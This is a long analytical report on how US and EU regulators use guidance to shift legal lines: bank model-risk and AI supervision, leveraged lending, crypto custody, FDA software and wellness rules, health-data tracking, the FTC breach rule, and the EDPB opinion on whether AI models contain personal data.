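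The American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade group, welcomed the exclusion. In *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026), the association's president, Rob Nichols, says regulators often evaluated banks' use of AI under the old framework, which predated generative AI. He says this created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and held back innovation. Nichols argues that clearly excluding the technology from the guidance will help banks of all sizes, particularly community banks, innovate responsibly.

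The American Banker columnist agrees that SR 11-7 suited large language models badly and that applying it rigidly slowed careful deployment, but expects that without it many banks will settle for a governance committee, a policy against unapproved tools and a list of approved ones. None of these proves that staff obey the policy. The column cites a Deloitte report in which close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, while only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Those figures cover companies in general, not banks specifically, and banks have been building risk departments for decades.

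The column is more convincing about agents. SR 11-7 assumed that each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance limits. When several agents work in a chain, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it can be hard to tell which model failed or who owned it. But this difficulty is also a reason to doubt that keeping the 2011 text would have helped much.

No one in this debate claims that the exclusion exempts banks. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but argues that banks must still address its risks. Similarly, Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that supervisors already have some tools for checking that these systems operate safely.

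### Examiners get new questions

The agencies promised a request for information, a formal set of questions to the public, on model risk, including banks' use of AI. The request was still only planned on 9 July 2026, according to a briefing by the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it does not appear to have been issued since.

By 12 June, regulators had begun asking banks about their use of AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state bank regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

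The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order that renamed the technology, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything the government used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) explains in the first footnote that the framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the rest. Less than seven months after the three agencies left these systems out of that guidance, the OCC had given its examiners sixteen headings for reviewing them.

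The headings include permitted uses, human oversight, testing, vendors and incident recovery. A bank may, for example, document what an agent may do, who can start it, which data it can reach and when a person must step in. The OCC uses "may" and "could" where the 2011 letter used "should". It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI.

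The April guidance and the November framework also differ on which systems pose the most risk. In April the agencies excluded software that follows fixed rules and reserved the most attention for complex, important models. In November the OCC suggested sorting AI systems by the consequences of failure, the authority they are given and the degree of human oversight. It noted that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The November test is more sensible for agents because what an agent has access to can matter more than how sophisticated it is.

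Morrison Foerster's client briefing, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), says that the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, but shows what examiners may consider. Banks heard much the same about the 2011 letter SR 11-7. Compliance officers who know what examiners may ask will prepare answers, and if examiners start to expect those answers, the framework could become binding in practice, as SR 11-7 did. The OCC has made that less likely by choosing softer verbs and planning regular updates. It is too early to tell whether it will happen, and the framework applies only to banks the OCC supervises.

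### Leveraged loans, crypto custody and credit refusals

The same three regulators had tried a similar approach with leveraged lending, loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt, often to pay for a buyout. In March 2013 guidance, they wrote that a bank's underwriting standards should be "clear, written and measurable", and that debt above six times a borrower's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation would raise concerns in most industries. The guidance did not prohibit larger loans, but a bank that made them could expect questions.

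Senator Pat Toomey asked the GAO about the leveraged lending guidance, and GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017) classified it as both a general statement of policy and a rule that Congress could review. Toomey promised to explore ways to hold the agencies accountable, the ABA Banking Journal reported, but Congress never overturned the guidance. The OCC and the FDIC withdrew it in December 2025. As with models, banks still had to lend safely and soundly, but without the guidance's numerical benchmark.

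On 31 March 2022 the staff of the SEC, the securities regulator, published Staff Accounting Bulletin 121, guidance on crypto assets that Congress later voted on. It said that a company holding crypto assets for customers should record a liability and a matching asset on its own balance sheet. Custodians do not normally do this with the shares they hold for clients. A larger balance sheet can mean more required capital for a bank, so the bulletin made crypto custody expensive for banks without forbidding it.

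The SEC issued the bulletin without notice and comment and did not send it to Congress. Senator Cynthia Lummis asked the GAO about it in August 2022, and the GAO concluded in October 2023 that it was a rule. Lummis then had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (Lummis 2023, *GAO Legal Decision Regarding SEC Staff Accounting Bulletin 121*). *The Congressional Review Act* (Brannon and Carey 2024) explains that Congress treats the printing of such a decision as if the agency had submitted the rule, so Congress can then consider a resolution against it.

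Both chambers passed the resolution in May 2024, but President Biden vetoed it and the House failed to override the veto. In January 2025, days after the change of administration, SEC staff withdrew the bulletin simply by publishing another one, Staff Accounting Bulletin 122.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer credit law, used guidance to take a strict position on AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, lenders must give specific reasons when they turn an applicant down. In a May 2022 circular, the bureau said this duty applied even when a lender's algorithm was too complex or opaque to explain. In September 2023 it added that lenders should not pick the nearest reason from its sample form if the form did not list the real one. For example, a lender whose model led it to reject someone because of their shopping habits would have to give that as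 the reason.

In May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. Lenders must still give rejected applicants specific reasons, because that duty comes from the 1974 act and Regulation B, the binding rule under it, and the bureau can't withdraw either by notice. Rejected applicants can also sue the lender. Bank customers have no comparable right to enforce the duty of safe and sound operation, so their protection under it depends on what examiners choose to ask.

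## How did FDA guidance move the line between software and medical device?

Guidance can decide whether the FDA regulates medical software at all, whereas banks stay under supervision whatever the guidance on models contains. The maker of a medical "device" must follow the FDA's rules on registration, labelling, quality and injury reporting, and often needs clearance or approval before selling it. These requirements don't apply to software outside the definition of a device. In September 2022 the FDA interpreted one exemption from that definition narrowly. On 6 January 2026 it relaxed that interpretation and, in a second document, its position on health wearables, although the statutory criteria had not changed.

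### What Congress exempted

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took five kinds of software out of the definition of a device. One of them is clinical decision support, software that helps doctors, nurses and other licensed professionals make decisions about patients. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the FDA's current text, reproduces its four criteria. The software has to meet all of them:

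- Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system" such as a heart monitor.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
- Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
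- It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Much depends on what counts as a "pattern" or a "recommendation", and the FDA has changed its interpretation. Its 2019 draft guidance proposed a category of low-risk software that was legally a device but that the agency would not regulate. According to an article in the National Law Review, the FDA dropped that category from the final guidance in September 2022. *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, from the law firm Akin Gump, describes the final text as significantly narrower than the draft, so that various products that would have been exempt no longer were.

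Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) is, despite its title, a transcript of that September 2022 text. The two versions compare as follows.

| Criterion | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | A pattern is multiple, sequential or repeated measurements | The same, but routine vital signs taken at separate visits are generally not a pattern |
| Medical information | Information that professionals normally discuss with each other or with patients | Information relevant to care, even if rarely discussed, as long as accepted sources support its relevance |
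| Recommendations | Software fails if it gives a single output or a risk score, or supports urgent decisions | A single output still fails, but the FDA will not enforce where only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Independent review | Plain-language account of the inputs, the algorithm's logic, the datasets and the validation; urgent uses fail | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as the user needs; urgent uses still fail |

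The changes to what counts as a pattern are small. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in the FDA Law Blog post *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, regard them as clarification, since the FDA had already accepted in 2022 that a single reading and continuous monitoring lie on a continuum. Software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings is still a device. The broader interpretation of medical information helps developers a little more, because it had been unclear what professionals "normally" discuss.

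Gonzalez and Newberger thought the 2022 disclosure demands for independent review were virtually impossible to meet, and they welcome the lighter version for companies with complex or secret algorithms. At a March 2026 town hall for industry, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff said that software built on a large language model could qualify as non-device software if it enabled a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA's examples of software that fails include a tool for planning follow-up after a mammogram, partly because the doctor cannot see which key variables influenced its recommendations. Few developers could supply that information for a language model, so the condition may be hard to meet.

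### One answer instead of a list

In 2022 the FDA treated software that gave a single output as a device because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It reasoned that doctors are more likely to accept an answer when they see only one than when they see several. A program that ranked the treatment options for an irregular heartbeat could therefore be exempt, but a program that named one treatment was a device. The FDA also counted any risk score for a specific disease as a single output, so all software that produced such scores was a device.

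Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) describes critics' argument that this forced developers to "engineer artificial choice" even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best option. The law firm's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the critics, who included the senator now chairing the Senate health committee, thought some of the FDA's conditions had no basis in the statute. They had a point, since advice to prescribe one particular drug is a recommendation in ordinary English. The list requirement also probably protected patients less than the FDA hoped, because a hurried doctor can take the first item on a ranked list.

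In 2026, the FDA still maintained that software giving a specific output fails the recommendations criterion, so it did not adopt the critics' reading. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria, the agency "intends to exercise enforcement discretion" and will not apply the device requirements. It also deleted the sentence about risk scores and the passage about doctors accepting single answers.

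The FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate, as another article in the National Law Review points out. One of the FDA's own examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, though doctors often have several defensible choices. The condition suits risk scores even less, since a probability is not one option among several. Staff at the FDA town hall said that discretion covers a single score where it is clinically appropriate to provide one, which is easier to show than that no alternative exists.

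### The heart-risk score

The FDA's first example under the new policy is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that doctors measure when they suspect heart failure. The program gives one number, so it fails the recommendations criterion. But the FDA will not enforce device requirements against it, because its inputs are ordinary medical information and a doctor has time to examine how it reached the number.

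If the developer adds data on genetic variants that have no established relevance to the prediction, the program becomes a device that the FDA will regulate, because genetic sequence data count as a pattern and the variants are not accepted medical information. The FDA will also regulate the program if the developer keeps the original inputs but predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, because a doctor whose patient may have a heart attack within a day does not have time to review the basis for the warning.

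Gonzalez and Newberger complained that developers could not tell which time frame was long enough. Staff at the town hall gave a partial answer, explaining that the problem is the urgency of the doctor's decision and that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still pass. The other examples suggest rough limits. A score for the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant escapes review, but a prediction of death in hospital from near real-time measurements does not.

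On 29 January, the FDA reissued the guidance after deleting leftover references to urgent decisions from the section on recommendations, since it now considers urgency under independent review. The list of examples at the end still mentions urgency under both recommendations and independent review.

### Why the FDA did not simply change its reading

Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the FDA chose enforcement discretion over a broader reading of "recommendations", since the result for developers is the same. They suggest that this choice left the agency free to withdraw the discretion.

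Under the statute, enforcement discretion gives the FDA more flexibility than accepting that a single recommendation meets the criterion. If the FDA accepted that, the software would no longer be a device. To regulate a product that turned out to be dangerous, the government would have to issue a final order, after notification and a comment period, finding that it was reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Otherwise, the FDA would have to reverse its interpretation and defend the new one in court. Under enforcement discretion the software is still a device, so the FDA only needs to announce that it will start enforcing. Until then, outsiders have little means of making it enforce, because courts rarely review an agency's decision not to.

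A company that sells a heart-risk score under this policy has no clearance to rely on if the FDA changes the policy. Companies that had planned around the discretion promised in the 2019 draft faced such a change in 2022, when the FDA removed that discretion.

### The blood pressure wristband

The other January document concerns "general wellness" products, which promote a healthy lifestyle. The Cures Act excludes wellness software from the definition of a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA goes further and declines to examine whether low-risk wellness products, including hardware, are devices.

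In 2025 WHOOP, a maker of screenless fitness bands, was selling Blood Pressure Insights, which gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP maintained that this was a wellness feature. FDA disagreed, and in July it sent the company a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). FDA argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that disclaimers could not change this. It cited WHOOP's promise of "medical-grade" insights, the green, yellow and orange gauge that displayed readings, and evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

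The FDA added that the feature would not be low-risk even if it were intended for wellness. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so a falsely low reading could reassure someone who needed treatment, and the delay could lead to a stroke or kidney failure. The agency also noted that it actively regulates other blood pressure monitors.

The FDA sent WHOOP the warning letter about its blood pressure feature less than a month after the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a House committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called the FDA's approach aggressive. WHOOP refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

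Less than six months after the warning letter, FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) allowed estimates of blood pressure, blood glucose and oxygen saturation as wellness features. The sensor must not pierce the skin, and the maker must not present the product as a substitute for an authorised device or prompt users towards specific medical action. Values that resemble clinical ones also need validation. The FDA's examples of acceptable products include a wristband that estimates blood pressure to assess activity and recovery, which is very close to what WHOOP sold. Gonzalez and Newberger conclude that the new text "guts" the warning letter.

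Validation partly answers the agency's earlier worry about falsely low readings, but the maker's own testing can be enough, and the FDA does not review it before sale. The guidance also still advises companies judging whether a product is low-risk to consider whether the FDA actively regulates products of the same type, a line the agency had quoted against WHOOP's wristband. The FDA still regulates blood pressure monitors, so the guidance contains both an argument against such a wristband and an example that permits one.

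Users may also find the permitted products confusing. A wristband may suggest seeing a health professional when a reading falls outside a range suited to wellness use, but the maker may not call the reading abnormal, name a condition or use a clinical threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger expect trouble when a product advises users to see a doctor without giving a reason. They also see a benefit for smaller companies, which had asked the FDA about features that large technology firms already sold and learned that their own versions were devices.

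On 17 June 2026 the agency closed the case in a short letter, FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), signed by the same official as the warning. It cited the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling, and stated that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the modified version. The FDA did not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much WHOOP conceded. It also did not declare that the feature was not a device, and its statement covered only the modified version.

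### A comment procedure with an exit

Congress holds the FDA to a stricter procedure for guidance than it does most agencies. The U.S. Code requires the FDA to ensure public participation before it implements guidance that makes an initial interpretation of a law, changes an interpretation or policy in more than a minor way, or deals with complex scientific or highly controversial issues. The FDA's regulation, *Good guidance practices* (21 CFR 10.115, 2019), calls these Level 1 documents. The agency must announce a draft in the Federal Register, invite comments and review them before it issues the final version. Unlike with a legislative rule, it does not have to publish responses to the comments.

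Level 2 documents, which set out existing practices or minor changes, take effect at once, and people can comment afterwards. The FDA can also issue a Level 1 document without prior comment if it determines that seeking comment first is "not feasible or appropriate".

The FDA issued neither of its 6 January documents as a draft first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes that were more than minor. The FDA labelled its 29 January correction Level 2, which is reasonable for a few deleted words. That label would be hard to defend for the earlier documents, since one created a new enforcement policy and the other allowed a type of product that the agency had called unlawful the previous summer. The FDA more likely relied on the exception for cases where comment is not feasible or appropriate, but there was no obvious emergency, as the 2022 guidance had been in place for more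 than three years.

RAPS's *Industry advises FDA not to issue more guidances* reports that the drug makers' association PhRMA and several other industry groups opposed wider use of this shortcut after the pandemic, during which the FDA had relied on exceptions. PhRMA accepted that some cases would justify it but did not want it to become the agency's general practice.

Seeking comment on draft guidance does not guarantee that people see what the final version will say. The FDA published a draft of its 2022 guidance, but the final version was so much stricter that companies never had the chance to comment on its main restrictions.

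The regulation also bars the FDA from using warning letters, which are not guidance, to announce new expectations to a broad audience for the first time. Gonzalez and Newberger think the agency invented the "inherently associated" test for the WHOOP letter. But the FDA wrote in that letter that it had long cleared blood pressure products as devices even when their labels never mentioned hypertension.

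### How much protection patients lose

Lawyers disagree about the size of the change. Covington considers the decision support revisions more measured than many expected, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, and it also covers the wellness document and the withdrawal a day later of a 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA had at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

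For the most part, the guidance moved the line only modestly for software that recommends a treatment. Developers could already offer a ranked list of treatments without FDA review, and offering a single recommendation is a small change from that. Software that reads scans or heart traces, warns of sepsis or advises patients directly on treatment is still a medical device.

Risk scores are a bigger change, because in 2022 developers could not have exempted them by presenting the output as a list. A hospital can now buy a heart-risk score whose accuracy the FDA has never checked, and the doctor has to judge whether the validation was sound. The agency has no specific recommendations on how developers should test whether doctors can do that. People who use wearables have even less protection, since they receive blood pressure estimates without a professional reviewing them first.

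The FDA can resume enforcement if products turn out to harm people, but it has made this more difficult to notice. The requirements it has stopped enforcing include the duty to report injuries and malfunctions, so it may have to learn of a faulty score from doctors, patients or the press.

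## How have data protection regulators stretched or narrowed the law?

Data protection duties apply only to information that the law defines as protected, so a regulator that reads the definition more broadly extends every duty attached to it. Since 2021 two American agencies have done this with health data. One lost in court, and the other wrote its reading into a binding rule. European regulators have had to consider whether an AI model itself contains personal data.

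### Hospital websites

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with "individually identifiable health information". This is information that relates to a person's health, care or payment for care, and that either identifies the person or gives a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to identify them.

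Many hospitals put tracking code on their websites that sends analytics or advertising companies the pages a visitor opens and the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. On 1 December 2022, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, published a bulletin on this practice (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2024). HHS took the view that an IP address combined with a visit to a public page about a specific condition could be enough to trigger the law, even if the visitor never logged in.

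Under this reading, HHS explains in the bulletin, a hospital that shares protected information with a tracking company needs a special contract with that company and a ground for sharing in HIPAA's Privacy Rule. If either is missing, the hospital needs a formal authorisation from each visitor, and a click on a cookie banner does not qualify. A promise by the tracking company to remove the protected information before saving the rest is not enough either. A hospital that shares information without meeting these requirements might have to notify the visitors, HHS and sometimes the press.

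The American Hospital Association, the Texas Hospital Association and a regional health system sued in November 2023. On 18 March 2024, days before its brief was due, HHS revised the bulletin so that data from a visit was protected only if the visit related to the visitor's own health. In its example, a hospital discloses protected information if someone viewing its list of cancer services wants a second opinion on a brain tumour, but not if the person viewing the same page is a student writing a term paper.

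The hospital's website collected the same data from patients and other visitors and could not tell them apart, so the only safe course was to treat everyone as a patient, as the original bulletin had required.

In *American Hospital Association v. Becerra*, decided on 20 June 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas declared this part of the bulletin unlawful. HHS had argued that the court could not review the bulletin because it carried a disclaimer that it lacked the force of law. Judge Mark Pittman reviewed it anyway because it created a new obligation in practice. HHS had never announced this reading, hospitals were not following it, other courts had rejected it, and federal agencies subject to HIPAA were breaking it themselves.

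The judge considered the definition unambiguous. Suppose the data show that John Smith opened a page for booking dialysis appointments. Smith might be a patient, a researcher, a hospital employee or someone helping a relative. HHS replied that, as a matter of common sense, some visitors come about their own health. The judge agreed, and would have agreed if HHS had said "most". But Congress wrote "relates to", not "may relate to", and it attached the words "reasonable basis" only to the question of identity. HHS had applied that looser standard to the condition about health, where the statute does not include it.

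That argument is strong, but the court's second one, that the data also don't identify anyone, is weaker. Under the statute, the test is whether information can identify a person. The judge in effect asked whether it could identify a person together with their illness, which repeats the first condition. HIPAA's regulations list IP addresses among the identifiers a hospital must remove under one standard method of anonymizing data. The judge does not discuss that list and calls the tracking data "inherently de-identified".

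The court decided the case on the definition, so it did not rule on whether HHS should have sought public comment first. It cancelled only the part of the bulletin about combining an IP address with a visit to a public page, and refused an injunction because the cancellation already gave the hospitals what they needed. The bulletin's advice on patient portals, appointment forms and hospitals' own apps remained in place.

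HHS filed a notice of appeal on 19 August and withdrew it ten days later, as Bloomberg Law's *HHS Withdraws Appeal Striking Guidance Against Web Tracking* (2024) reported. In July 2026 the bulletin was still on the department's website, under a notice that HHS was "evaluating its next steps". Hospitals still have reason to be careful because patients can sue over the same trackers under wiretapping laws. Morrison Foerster expected those suits to continue.

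### Health apps and the rule nobody had enforced

HIPAA does not cover most health apps, because their developers are usually not hospitals, insurers or contractors to either. In 2009 Congress filled part of this gap by telling the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to write a rule for companies that offer "personal health records", electronic records that can draw on several sources and that the individual controls. The resulting Health Breach Notification Rule requires these companies to tell their users and the FTC when someone acquires the users' data without authorisation, and to tell the media as well about larger breaches. Kelley Drye's *Health and Fitness Apps and IoT Technologies Should Take Note* reports that the FTC described the rule as narrow at the time.

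For more than a decade, the FTC brought no case under its Health Breach Notification Rule. In 2020 the agency held a routine review of the rule and received 26 comments. Many asked it to clarify that the rule covered apps, and none opposed the idea. But in September 2021, before proposing any amendment, the commission voted 3–2 to issue a policy statement, *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices*.

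The FTC's statement applied the rule to health apps. The rule protects health information that a "health care provider" creates or receives. The statutory definition of a provider ends with a catch-all for anyone else who furnishes "health care services or supplies", and the FTC decided that health app developers furnish them. An app must also be able to draw information from several sources. The FTC considered that a blood sugar app met this requirement if users typed in their readings and the app took only dates from the phone's calendar.

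The FTC then read "breach" to include a company's own sharing of data without its users' permission. This was probably the most important step, because it turned a rule about hacking into something close to a privacy rule. It also had the strongest textual support, since the rule already defined a breach as an acquisition of data "without the authorization of the individual". Penalties could reach $43,792 per violation per day.

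The FTC brought the first case in February 2023 against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs. According to the FTC, the company had promised never to share health information with advertisers, then shared it with Facebook, Google and others for years. In August 2019 it compiled lists of users who had bought particular drugs, such as those for heart disease, and uploaded their email addresses and phone numbers to Facebook to target them with advertisements. The FTC alleged that GoodRx violated the rule by not notifying anyone. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million, and in May the maker of the ovulation app Premom agreed to pay $100,000. Both companies settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's reading.

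The GoodRx case is also weak evidence that the policy statement was needed. The company received data from pharmacies and from the firms that manage drug benefits, so it held ordinary medical records from several sources. Commissioner Christine Wilson wrote in a concurring statement that the company had violated the 2009 rule on a plain reading, regardless of the 2021 statement. The Premom case came closer to testing the new reading because Premom's users entered their own data.

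The FTC proposed to write its interpretation into the rule in June 2023 and received about 120 comments. Most supported the proposal, but several trade associations objected that Congress had meant to cover only a small set of records. The final text, the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), took effect on 29 July 2024. It covers online services that let people track their medications, symptoms, fitness, fertility, sleep or diet, among many other things, and it defines a breach to include unauthorised disclosure.

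Two of the five commissioners dissented. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024), which Commissioner Andrew Ferguson joined, welcomed the FTC's use of a comment procedure after what Holyoak called acting "by fiat" in 2021, and argued that the rule would have been unnecessary if the policy statement had had any force. But she thought the rule went beyond the statute. She argued that the definition of a provider lists hospitals, doctors and similar professionals before its catch-all, and courts normally read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things like those already listed. She also argued that the FTC's reading is circular, because a developer holds health records if its data came from a health care provider, and the FTC treats the developer itself as that provider.

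The majority answered that Holyoak's reading gave the catch-all no effect. She replied that limiting a phrase to similar cases does not make it meaningless. That seems right, though it is unclear which similar providers the long lists had missed.

Holyoak's objection to the rule's outer boundary is harder to answer. Commenters had worried that a shop selling vitamins or shampoo through an app would become a health care provider. The FTC responded in the explanatory text published with the rule, limiting coverage to services "more than tangentially" related to health. Holyoak asked whether a petrol station with a loyalty app would cross that line by selling Advil, and whether adding pregnancy tests would make a difference. The limit is not in the rule and was not in the proposal, so nobody could comment on it. Even after a full rulemaking, the FTC was still using interpretation to decide which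 borderline services were covered.

By September 2026 Ferguson was chairman and all the remaining commissioners were Republican appointees. On 9 September they withdrew the 2021 statement, explaining that the 2024 rule had superseded it and that the agency wanted to avoid unnecessary guidance (ASHE, *FTC rescinds policy statement extending breach notification rule to apps, devices*). An FTC spokesperson told CyberScoop that the rule still covers health apps (*FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers*).

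The withdrawal changed very little in law. If the FTC had stopped at the policy statement, the same half-page notice would have removed its official position that apps are covered. To remove that position now, it has to go through notice and comment again, as Holyoak and Ferguson would presumably insist.

The FTC can still choose its cases. *What to Expect from New FTC Leadership on Digital Health Care*, a law firm's briefing, predicts that the agency will mostly act against conduct that would have broken the rule even before 2024. In *Ring the Alarm*, a note in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Tatum (2026) defends the agency's authority but warns that inconsistent enforcement has exposed the rule to closer procedural scrutiny.

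### Is an AI model personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. National authorities enforce it and sit on the European Data Protection Board, which publishes guidelines and opinions interpreting it. In 2024 the Irish authority, which supervises many of the largest American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, asked the Board how the GDPR applies to AI models.

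Data protection authorities did not all agree on whether large language models store personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that they do not, because training breaks text into fragments and turns it into statistical weights. If that is right, the GDPR governs the training data and the chatbot's answers, but a company can hold or pass on the model itself without any data protection duty.

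The Board declined to go that far. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, it said that authorities must judge each model individually. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two risks are both insignificant: that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that a user obtains such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

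A model is not anonymous if it has memorised a private individual's phone number from a web page and a fairly simple prompt makes it repeat the number, even if almost all its other answers are harmless. A model that a company has deliberately tuned on one person's recordings to imitate their voice is not anonymous either.

The Board also listed evidence that could help a developer, such as having filtered personal data out before training, used training methods that limit memorisation, or tested the model against known attacks. One such attack is membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. None of these measures is compulsory, and the Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant". But in practice the burden falls on the developer, because one that cannot document its claim risks breaching the GDPR's accountability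 duty.

On the legal basis for training, the Board was more accommodating. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only on one of a few grounds. Consent is one, but a developer that copies billions of web pages cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned in them. The usual alternative is "legitimate interest", and the Board accepted that developers may be able to rely on it both to train models and to run them. They have to pass the following test:

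- The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. Building a conversational assistant or a fraud detector can qualify.
- The processing must be necessary. A developer that could achieve the same result with less personal data, or none, fails here.
- The interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people concerned. Much depends on whether they could reasonably expect this use, for example whether they made the data public themselves and know that it is online.

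A developer that would fail the last step can add safeguards, such as excluding certain websites from its scraping or letting people opt out before training begins. These must go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The test is an old one, and the opinion neither clearly loosens nor clearly tightens the law. It disappointed those who thought training on scraped data always requires consent and those who hoped a finished model would fall outside the law.

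The anonymity test matters most when the training was unlawful. An authority can then fine the developer or order it to delete data, and possibly the model. But if the developer has made the model anonymous afterwards, the Board considers that the GDPR no longer applies to operating it, and that the earlier violation does not make its operation unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, another company that wants to use it should check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

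In an early case, the Irish authority asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI on European users' public posts, and Meta did so in June 2024. It went ahead in May 2025 after changing its notices and objection forms. A German consumer organisation sought an injunction, but on 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused, taking the preliminary view that Meta could rely on legitimate interest.

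The opinion does not bind companies, but the authorities have more reason to follow it. If one of them departs from it, another authority or the Commission can take the matter to the Board, which can then issue a binding decision. No comparable procedure backs American policy statements.

### A court ruling and a proposed amendment

In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice clarified who must be able to identify a person for data to count as personal. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the failed bank Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told the commenters it would do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, found that the agency should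 have told them.

The Court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. If Deloitte had no reasonable means of finding out who wrote a comment, the comment might not be personal data in Deloitte's hands. But the duty to inform people is judged from the position of whoever collected the data, at the time of collection. The agency held the key, so it could not rely on Deloitte's inability to identify the commenters. The judgment concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

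On the Court's reasoning, the same AI model could be personal data for its developer but not for a firm that uses it, though the Board's opinion leaves little room for that argument. A developer with the training data and full access to the model may be able to recover names from it, while a small firm that runs the model for customer service cannot. The argument is weaker if the firm's customers can extract the names with ordinary prompts, because the firm would then be giving them personal data. It also does not help the developer, whose duties when it collects the data depend on what the developer itself can identify.

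On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. A new article would also confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest for AI, with safeguards including an unconditional right to object. In February 2026 the Board and the EDPS urged Parliament and the Council to reject the new definition, saying it went well beyond the Court's case law.

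The Commission proposed these GDPR changes alongside its amendment to the AI Act, but in a separate bill. The amendment became law in July 2026, while the GDPR changes still need agreement between Parliament and the Council. For now, the Board's opinion remains the authorities' common interpretation.

### Why the outcomes differed

The Texas court ruled against HHS because the statute did not allow its reading, and did not decide whether HHS was wrong to skip the comment procedure. A rule with the same content would have failed for the same reason. The FTC did use the comment procedure, and the resulting rule protected its reading from a new majority that disliked it.

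The FTC's statute was not obviously clearer than HHS's. The FTC's rule borrows its definition of health information from the same section of US law that HHS was interpreting, and treating an app developer as a health care provider seems about as much of a stretch as anything in the HHS bulletin. The FTC's text did give it better support on unauthorised sharing. Much of the remaining difference is in who had a reason to contest the agency's reading. Trackers were on hospital websites across the country, so a trade association could spread the cost of one lawsuit over all its members. GoodRx faced a $1.5 million payment and would have had to defend a broken promise to its users in open court. A company with better facts could still challenge the 2024 definitions, and might win.

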